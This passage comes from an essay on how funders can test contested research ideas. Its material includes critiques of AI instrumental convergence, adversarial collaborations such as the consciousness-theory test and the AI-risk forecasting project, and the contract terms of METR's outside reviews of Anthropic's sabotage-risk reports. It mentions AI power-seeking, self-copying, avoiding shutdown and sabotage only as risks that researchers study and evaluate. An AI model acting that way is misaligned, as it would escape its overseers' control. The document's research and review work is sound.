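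Gallow then imagined an AI whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asked which choices it would favour. If it has *n* options and its desires don't favour any of them, each has a probability of 1/*n*, so an option is "convergent" if its probability is higher than that. He found a bias towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's present desires, or give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concluded that these results "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion.

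This result is useful but narrow. Gallow assumed only for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are picked at random, and nobody builds AI that way. Critics also objected that his simplest models leave out an agent's ability to gain power now and use it later, which is what makes power attractive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional versions of the argument may fail when people know nothing about an AI's goals, but they consider the issue unresolved. Theirs is not quite an outside opinion, because Simon Goldstein was a fellow in the same programme.

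Nathaniel Sharadin, another fellow, found a hidden assumption in the same idea. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* explains that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but philosophers have proposed others, and the argument may not work equally well with all of them.

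*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a later paper from outside the fellowship, concludes that the idea contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much, because people often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This position is much more precise than the one Bostrom's critics and supporters started with, and it identifies which agents to worry about.

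The fellowship's main weakness was that its members reviewed one another's work. Gallow thanked Hendrycks and about nine other participants for their comments, and an organizer and a fellow edited the special issue. Some fellows published in journals whose editors CAIS did not choose, such as *Inquiry* and *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Those papers are better evidence that the work meets the profession's standards.

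The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has since recruited from other fields. Its *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) is a three-month programme for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related subjects, who define their own research directions. They are therefore freer to conclude that the organizers are asking the wrong questions, though three months is a short time to learn a new subject and find its mistakes.

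### Open programmes

Larger funders can invite proposals from any researcher, but they have to describe what they want. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 areas, described the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and left some money for other topics. Disclosing the bias helps applicants see where the funder may be a poor judge. But someone who wants to show that one of the 21 areas is a dead end must still convince evaluators who probably chose it because they thought it promising.

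The British government has funded mathematical work on AI safety on a larger scale than CAIS has. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million. The programme's central idea is that an AI system should come with a mathematical guarantee that its actions are safe, based on a formal model of the part of the world it affects. Developing such guarantees requires mathematicians and computer scientists as well as AI researchers. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, and invited researchers from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science.

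The Alignment Project's design gives researchers more opportunity than ARIA's to show that an idea fails. ARIA started from a particular approach, and people who apply to build part of a system usually believe that the system can work. If the formal model leaves out something important, a proof based on it may be correct and still give no protection. A team paid to produce proofs has little reason to look for such omissions. The Alignment Project asked a broader set of questions, and a complexity theorist can answer some of them by proving that a proposed safety method cannot work. A funder committed to one approach could get the same benefit by reserving part of its budget for people who try to prove that the approach fails, and paying them the same whether or not they succeed.

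## Adversarial collaboration: paying opponents to design one test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a single study together and say beforehand what each possible result would mean. An opponent sees every decision before data are collected, so neither the researchers nor the funder can easily bias the study towards the answer they want. If a funder instead pays one team to build on an idea and another to attack it, each team will choose the tests it expects to go well, and the two sets of findings may not address the same questions.

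### Kahneman's proposal

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method. His lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, for the website Edge, traces it to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. The two had run a series of experiments on visual perception together but explained the results differently. Kahneman would design an experiment that he thought Treisman's theory could not explain, and she would agree that the result he expected would count against her. The result would come out as he expected, but within minutes she would reconcile it with her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory, and he remarked that an unwelcome result seemed to make people cleverer.

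He attributed this to people normally reasoning forwards, from a theory to its consequences. A good test has a possible result that the theory can fit only with an extra assumption. That assumption is hard to think of in advance, so the theory's supporters accept the test as fair. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to the assumption, which is much easier. They can therefore agree to a test and later reject it without acting in bad faith at either point.

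In 2001 Kahneman published a procedure for adversarial collaboration, after a long and sometimes unpleasant project with another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig. Other researchers have since added to it. The opponents first agree on what they disagree about. Some disputes end here, because the two sides have been using the same word for different things. Otherwise each side derives a prediction from its own view that conflicts with the other's. They write down the predictions, the methods and what they will conclude from each outcome, and register the document before anyone collects data. People with no stake in the dispute run the study, and an arbiter whom both sides trust keeps records and settles arguments about what each side promised. The opponents then publish the results together, and each side can say where it still disagrees.

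Kahneman and Hertwig also required both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive. Each could then propose another experiment, so a loser with a clever new explanation has to turn it into a new prediction.

Kahneman thought most researchers unknowingly favour their own theories by choosing experiments likely to support them. A reviewer who checks only how carefully they ran those experiments will miss this, just as the standard checklist missed the bias in industry-funded drug trials. An opponent pushes for experiments that might count against the theory. In all three of Kahneman's own experimental collaborations, the results were messy and both sides made predictions that failed. This disappointed him at first, but he later decided it was a good outcome, because neither side was likely to concede and everyone else could now see the weaknesses of both theories.

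The method can also work without an experiment. Two former friends once wrote an aggressive comment on one of Kahneman's papers. The day before his reply was due, he suggested replacing the exchange with a joint article that began with what they agreed on and then set out their disagreements topic by topic. He thought the result was far better for everyone. Many AI safety arguments can't be tested soon, so a commissioner could ask two opposed reviewers to write an article like this instead of separate reports. Utts and Hyman, who reviewed remote viewing for the CIA, did some of this when they worked out where they differed.

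Such articles can take years. Kahneman needed six or seven to write one with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuitions that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, but neither changed his general attitude toward it.

### What participants say about it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked participants in adversarial collaborations how their projects had gone. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters.

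Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project of similar size, mainly because of long discussions about definitions and methods. But when asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. A majority thought the research was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Some found that the early arguments saved time later, because both sides had already agreed on what a good study looked like. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although nine of them said it would depend on the opponent or the question.

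Fewer reported a change of mind. About 34% said they or their opponent had shifted, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for example that each side now knew when its theory held. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent's view, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. If any of these studies did favour one side, either the losing researchers did not answer the survey or some of them misjudged the result.

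The survey's main weakness is that it covers only people who finished their collaborations, or nearly did. Isch and colleagues contacted the researchers from one collaboration that had broken down, but none of them replied. The 27 people who would repeat the experience are 93% of those who answered but only 31% of those contacted, and the views of the 58 who didn't answer are unknown. Tetlock and Clark had also argued for adversarial collaboration before they surveyed its participants, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which pays for such projects, helped to fund the survey.

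The respondents' advice is still useful. They recommended involving junior researchers, who are less committed to either theory, and writing an agreement beforehand that serves "almost as a contract". In one project, both sides promised to publish regardless of which theory did better. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which.

They also advised choosing an opponent who is open, calm and generous. This is sensible for two academics who want to finish a paper, but riskier for an organization paying to have its own idea examined, because it may mistake a mild critic for an open-minded one. It could avoid this by letting the idea's critics choose their representative. If the leading critics refuse to take part, Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who share their view but have less invested in it.

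### Testing two theories of consciousness

One of the most ambitious adversarial collaborations concerned how the brain produces conscious experience. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for it as part of a programme that, according to Kahneman, was spending $20 million on five such projects. Before then, researchers had mostly tested theories of consciousness one at a time, with methods that suited the theory's supporters.

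The project compared two of the best-known theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory, whose leading proponent is Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts could do. Its supporters expect to find such a network mainly at the back of the brain's outer layer. Global neuronal workspace theory, represented by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to that network.

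A small group met in Seattle in early 2018 to look for predictions on which the theories conflict. Over the following months, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, worked with Tononi, Dehaene and others to turn these predictions into experiments. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out which results would support each theory, count against it or be inconclusive.

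In the first experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object, so only some images were relevant to the task. Brain activity that reflects conscious experience should appear for the irrelevant images too, because people still see them.

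The team used three methods because each has limitations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (120 people) shows fairly precisely where brain activity occurs but is slow. Magnetoencephalography (102 people), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, is fast but less precise about location. Electrodes inside the skull (34 epilepsy patients) are both fast and precise but cover only parts of the brain. At least two laboratories collected data with each method. For the two scanning methods, the team developed its analysis on a third of the data and then ran it on the rest.

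The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, seven years after the Seattle meeting. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported serious problems for both theories.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Predicted the back of the brain, and the team found both the kind of image and its direction there | Predicted the front as well, but the team found little there except the kind of image |
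| What happens while an image stays on the screen? | Predicted continuous activity at the back, which the team found, though information about direction faded after half a second | Predicted a burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears, but the second was missing |
| Which areas synchronize? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back, which the team did not find | Predicted brief synchrony with the front, which appeared only in an extra analysis outside the registered test |

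The missing burst is the most damaging result for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. The lack of lasting synchrony is the most damaging result for integrated information theory, but the evidence is thinner because the areas that handle the first stages of vision contained only 12 electrodes, compared with 472 at the front.

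The failures are more informative than the successes. A theory could pass a test if the predicted pattern appeared for only some features of the images, so even a false theory had a fair chance of passing. Several other theories also place conscious vision at the back of the brain, so success on that point supports them all. Tononi's side had not treated the location of the information as a critical test of its theory.

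Ferrante and colleagues say that only theory-neutral teams did the research, and that they kept the theories' proponents away from collecting and analysing the data. But a web page by ARC-COGITATE, the collaboration behind the study, names Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as the lead investigator at one of the three sites that recorded from electrodes. Her dual role probably didn't help the theory, because other people collected that site's data and the theory did badly on a test that relied on such recordings. Still, an outsider who reads only that neutral teams did everything would get a slightly wrong impression, so a collaboration should say plainly where it could not keep the roles apart.

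### How each side read the results

The project required both sides to promise to take unwelcome results seriously. Kahneman predicted that they would break the promise, and he was largely right.

Supporters of integrated information theory wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. They gave several reasons to discount the missing synchrony, including that there were too few electrodes in the right places, which the neutral researchers also acknowledged. They also objected that the analysis had included electrodes that the registered plan would have left out. Readers can easily check this complaint because the plan is public, and the neutral researchers reported similar results with a stricter selection.

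The supporters also suggested that they had named the wrong frequency, because they had predicted fast "gamma" rhythms and some synchrony had appeared at lower frequencies. This looks like a case of the 15-point benefit. The slower synchrony lasted less than 0.75 seconds, while the theory required it to last as long as the experience, and the brain's immediate response to the image appearing could explain most of it. The suggestion may still be right, but it needs its own test.

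*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 article on how researchers measure consciousness, notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data. The 2023 protocol predicted the second burst if people consciously noticed the image disappearing, so a supporter could argue that they had not noticed. Ferrante and colleagues consider the change to a blank screen a clear change in what people experienced, which the theory should explain. The two sides could have avoided this ambiguity by agreeing beforehand on how to tell whether participants had noticed.

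Both theories also combine an abstract account of what consciousness is with a claim about where in the brain it happens. The study tested only the claim about location, so a theorist can give that up and keep the abstract account, as Ferrante and colleagues themselves point out.

Kahneman expected all this and didn't think it made such projects pointless. A theory's defenders may refine it in ways that lead to new discoveries, or may only patch it after each failure. He thought that everyone except the theorist eventually sees which is happening. Tononi's supporters have said that animal experiments with denser electrodes could settle the question of synchrony. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi, have since registered tests in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026). If the synchrony is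 missing there too, Tononi's supporters will find it much harder to blame the electrodes.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The team had announced its first results in June 2023, almost two years before the *Nature* article. *Science*, *Nature*, *The New York Times* and *The Economist* covered them. On 16 September, 124 researchers and philosophers published an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* describes the letter as unprecedented in the field and as an apparent reaction to the media coverage.

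The dispute continued in *Nature Neuroscience*. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the accusation and considered what the field could learn from the dispute.

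"Pseudoscience" is a harsh word for a theory whose supporters registered a prediction, let other people test it and saw it fail publicly. But the critics have a point about the study's limits, and Ferrante and colleagues agree that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. A newspaper reader told that the theory had done fairly well in a rigorous contest could easily have concluded that the evidence supported the whole theory, when it concerned only some claims about brain areas.

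The contest also raised the standing of both theories before it produced any results. The organizers chose them because they were prominent in consciousness research, and being chosen makes a theory look even more prominent. People who thought one of the theories didn't belong in the contest had no side to join. An adversarial collaboration can examine only the disagreements between its participants. An organization that commissions one for an unconventional idea should therefore ask outsiders whether they dispute anything both sides accept, and publish a list of the claims the test will not examine.

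### Sceptics and worried experts on AI risk

No experiment can show whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so an adversarial collaboration on that question needs another kind of test. The Forecasting Research Institute tried such a collaboration in April and May 2023, the same spring that superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

The 2023 project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, partly to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Their final predictions differed widely on several major risks. The new project was meant to find out why they disagreed about AI.

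The institute recruited 11 people who thought the risk was very low and 11 who thought it was high. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's view of the main issue. A good crux would have an answer by 2030, so that both sides could learn from it long before 2100.

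| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
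| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Persuasion may not have been the cause, since many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard. The institute had also picked people for their strong disagreement, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give slightly milder ones when asked again. A third group that made the same forecasts twice without meeting opponents would have shown how much forecasts change without debate.

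The rest of the table is more informative than the changes in the forecasts. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave fairly similar chances of severe harm (extinction, or a large fall in population or well-being) over 1,000 years. They disagreed mainly about speed. The sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI that can do most intellectual work and AI that runs the world, while the concerned group expected a quick transition. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

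The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader who compared the summaries noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point about its own position, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same point to Carlsmith. Someone who misses it will see the concerned view as a long chain of unlikely steps, and the sceptics did tend to distrust arguments with many steps.

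Readers also discussed why the concerned group relied on such arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue at length, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another agreed that this was probably the reason, but replied that it doesn't make the arguments more reliable. This reader wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is unlikely to be an exception if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records.

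The choice of participants limits what the project can show. Open Philanthropy's staff and other people in effective altruism suggested the concerned experts, so the funder helped choose who represented the view closest to its own. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The groups therefore differed in profession as well as opinion, and sceptical AI researchers might have raised different objections. The typical sceptic also worked two and a half times as long as the typical concerned participant.

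### How much a crux would settle

The institute scored each crux by how much its answer was expected to change people's forecasts and narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. An invented example with one person from each side shows how such a score can work.

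| Forecast | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities by 2030 | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 26% | 0.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 16% | 0.05% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |

Each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by probability, must average to their present forecast. For the concerned person, 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. Someone whose forecasts failed this check would be expecting to change their mind in a known direction, and should do so now.

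The two people are now 19.88 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 25.6 points if evaluators found the abilities and shrink to 15.95 if they didn't. With a 30% chance of finding them, halfway between the two people's estimates, the expected gap is 0.3 × 25.6 + 0.7 × 15.95, or about 18.85 points. Resolving the crux would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average, or 5%.

The institute expected roughly the same from one of its best real cruxes, which would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair of participants. It concluded that most of the disagreement about 2100 does not come from different expectations about the years before 2030.

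The example shows why a high score is hard to get. On average, the gap shrinks only because the two people disagree about what evaluators will find. If both had assigned the same probability to each possible finding, the expected gap would have equaled the present one. The answer could still change both people's minds a great deal, but neither could expect it to narrow the gap.

The score also depends on whether the commissioner measures disagreement as a ratio or in percentage points. In the example, the concerned person's estimate is now about 167 times the sceptic's. If evaluators found the abilities, the sceptic's estimate would more than triple and the ratio would fall to 65, although the gap in percentage points would grow. If they found nothing, the ratio would rise to 320. The sceptic's changes are tiny in percentage points, but a government deciding whether a risk deserves any attention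 might care more about them than about whether the concerned person says 16% or 26%.

The two groups mostly had different cruxes, so many answers that would change one group's views would not change the other's. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power, because theory had not persuaded them but demonstrations might. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, though often debated, were poor cruxes for both groups.

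One very informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It is reasonable for an individual to consider this, since peers may notice something new. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the whole group may fail to respond to evidence that should change their minds. A commissioner could reduce this problem by collecting each participant's forecasts privately before showing anyone the group's.

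A peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The project did little to settle the argument, but it recorded both sides' answers to a list of dated questions. In 2030 anyone will be able to see whose short-term expectations were better, and whether participants change their views as much as they said they would.

### Scoring the earlier tournament

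Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 shorter-term questions, out of the tournament's 172, that now have answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
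| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly exaggerates the evidence because all four questions depended on how fast AI was improving. Anyone who misjudged that would probably have got all four wrong.

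The experts did worse on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They may simply have expected all new technology to arrive sooner, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. Across all the questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

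Neither group did better than simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a good reason to commission several forecasters instead of one famous one.

The institute found essentially no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and how worried they were about existential risks. It had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust. The result weakens the argument that people should adopt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because of their record, but it doesn't support the concerned experts' higher estimates either.

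More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Using AI to set up the test

Most of these projects took a long time before anyone collected data, because the opponents first had to agree on what they disputed and then on an experiment that would distinguish between their views. Language models may be able to do some of this work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried them on a dispute between two groups of psychologists in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026). Barbara Mellers had been the arbiter between Kahneman and Hertwig 25 years earlier.

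People who look at a display of many faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to an ethnic minority. The two groups disagreed about whether the error grows when the minority in the display is also a minority in the viewer's own community. The language models extracted each side's claims, organized them to show the central disagreements, and proposed initial experimental designs. The researchers then refined these and registered two experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities.

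People overestimated the share of minority faces, and overestimated it more when that group was also a minority where they lived. After the two sides saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together. This is a better outcome than Kahneman usually got, but the AI may have had little to do with it. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their procedure with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. The dispute was also unusually easy to settle, because it was about the size of one effect that an experiment could measure directly.

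Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI system can also act as an impartial observer, which makes the process seem fairer to both sides. Whether it is fair depends partly on the system's instructions, so both sides should approve them. In a dispute like the one about AI risk, a language model could compare each side's account of its own position with the opponent's summary of it, though it could not supply a decisive experiment. This comparison might have shown the sceptics in the first week that their summary left out the concerned group's first point.

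## Contract terms: access, money, editing and the right to publish

In an adversarial collaboration, each side objects if the other hides data or rewrites a conclusion. A reviewer who works for a single commissioner has no such opponent, so the contract has to provide more of the protection against both. AI companies have arranged several outside reviews since 2025, and the reviewers have often published the terms. In the table, "stricter" means stricter on the commissioner.

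| Term | Stricter choice | Looser choice |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A third party pays, or the fee is fixed and doesn't depend on the verdict | The commissioner pays if it accepts the report, and may offer more work |
| Access | The reviewer decides what to ask for and whom to interview | The commissioner supplies a set of documents |
| Confidentiality | The reviewer may publish anything not on an agreed list of secrets | Everything is secret unless the commissioner releases it |
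| Editing | The commissioner may correct facts and remove listed secrets, and the report marks each removal | The commissioner approves the text |
| Publication | The reviewer publishes by a fixed date | The commissioner can delay or veto the report |
| Disclosure of the funder | Contributors and readers know from the start who is paying | The funder's name comes out later or not at all |
| Recommendations | The commissioner answers each one in public | The commissioner uses what it likes and says nothing about the rest |

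### Who pays, and when

A commissioner that pays only on acceptance can hold back the fee until the reviewer softens the report, while one that pays everything in advance has no protection against careless work. A reasonable compromise is to pay part of the fee at the start and the rest when the reviewer delivers a report that an outsider judges to have covered the agreed questions.

A reviewer that takes no fee can still depend on the companies it reviews. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to their models, and it needs their cooperation for its next review. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar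 for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful reviewer should usually leave out claims it can't defend. But readers can't check whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. A commenter under the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A contract could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for several years and letting the company end it early only for listed reasons, such as a leak. The company would then risk being stuck with a mediocre reviewer, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one if the contract lasts two or three years instead of ten.

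### What the reviewer can see

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Every extra person who sees how a model works could leak the details to a competitor or an attacker, and answering questions can take staff away from their own work for weeks. But a reviewer who sees only what the company selects can't discover what it overlooked.

One of the lighter arrangements covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, interviewed the model before its release. Anthropic included the results in its system card, which describes the model and the tests done on it. The external evaluation takes up about a page of a longer chapter on Anthropic's own welfare findings. Eleos also published an account on its website, so readers didn't have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

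The two organizations later presented their findings together, which let the audience question both sides but may also have made the reviewer look like a partner. According to NYU's announcement (2025), both had emphasized that people should not take the evidence at face value. This caution was appropriate because interviews can't show how training shaped a model's answers. Checking that would require access to training records and to the people who made the decisions. Still, a short outside assessment was a sensible way to start, since nobody yet knows how to measure an AI system's welfare.

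METR had far more access when it examined Anthropic's report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team started work on 20 August with an unredacted draft and soon received a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of one of the models.

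METR then listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one and explain why. One was that Anthropic had not held back any information that researchers would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to make the list available to its employees, so that people who knew the facts could see what Anthropic had told METR. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

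This procedure uncovered at least one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training put only negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes before responding. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had received only the finished report would have had little reason to ask for more detail.

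The review led to other changes too. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one lists 3 and 9. But METR had no direct way to verify some of what it was told, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into one model than another.

### Keeping secrets

A reviewer who sees secrets has to promise to protect them, so readers have to trust conclusions based on evidence they can't see. Anthropic and METR partly addressed this by having METR comment publicly on the redactions.

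In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and read all five passages redacted from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that publishing any of them in full would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's criticisms were minor. Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. METR also thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little harm to itself.

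This arrangement is good because a company has a reason to redact less when it knows an outsider will judge its redactions. However, it covers only the report itself. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the answers. Some of those answers led METR to withdraw or downgrade a criticism. METR marked withdrawn criticisms as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can see that METR had an objection and that something satisfied it, but often not what. A contract could require the company to provide a publishable summary whenever a private answer removes a significant criticism.

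Confidentiality can also cover the existence of a review. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. Without such permission, a company could commission a review, dislike the result and suppress it without the public knowing.

### Editing, delay and the veto

Most commissioners want to see a report before publication, often with good reason, because they can catch factual errors and secrets that the reviewer included by accident. In 2025, METR called such a review a reasonable expectation, given how sensitive the material was. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaks and not for unwelcome conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

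The 2026 terms were looser and gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot and hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. METR made only one edit to the March review, rephrasing a minor issue to reveal less about how two models differed in their training.

That spring, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting, on the risk that AI would automate scientific research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if that evidence had been all it had. Anthropic again had a veto and again did not use it, despite this criticism.

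METR had also found an error in how Anthropic described the survey. Five employees had first given answers that suggested a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with them, then wrote that none of the participants thought the model had reached the threshold. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's correspondence showed that one of the five never directly answered the question.

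Anthropic's decision to allow publication is decent evidence that it wanted honest criticism. Using its veto would also have been embarrassing, since METR could say that the review was under way. But even an unused veto can influence a report. A reviewer who wants the report published may choose milder words in the first draft, and no record of edits would show this.

For both 2026 reviews, METR published one version about the report it first received and another about a revised report. A company deserves credit for fixing a fault before publication, but if the reviewer then deletes the criticism, readers can't tell that the original was faulty. Publishing both versions solves this common problem. In March, the second version dropped two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already resolved. In the spring, the second version described corrections that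 METR expected but Anthropic had not yet published, and METR told readers to use the first version.

For its report on four companies, METR removed the companies' right to veto the public report but let them decide which of their secrets to release. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. In return, any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

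A silent exit can distort the results almost as much as a veto. Suppose 100 companies begin a review, 30 of them have a serious problem, and half of those 30 leave without the public knowing. Readers see serious problems at 15 of 85 companies, or about 18%, when the true figure is 30%. If the departures were public, readers would at least know that 15 companies left and could ask why. Nobody outside the process can tell whether a fifth company joined METR's project and dropped out.

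METR offered these terms because the process was new and companies might have refused stricter ones, which is a fair reason for a first attempt. In later rounds, a reviewer could announce the participants at the start and still let them leave.

A short delay in publication is easier to justify than a veto. If a reviewer finds a security flaw, publishing it immediately could help attackers, so the company needs time to fix it. The contract should set the length of the delay and let the reviewer publish when it ends, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Reviewers' names can also stay private without much loss, as they did when Open Philanthropy published its reviews of MIRI's papers.

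### Telling people who paid

Readers need to know who funded a review because sponsored research tends to favour its sponsor. The people who do the work need to know too, but some contributors to the FrontierMath benchmark were not told who was funding it.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI systems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write it, and OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch did not publicly disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and advertised its record score on the benchmark.

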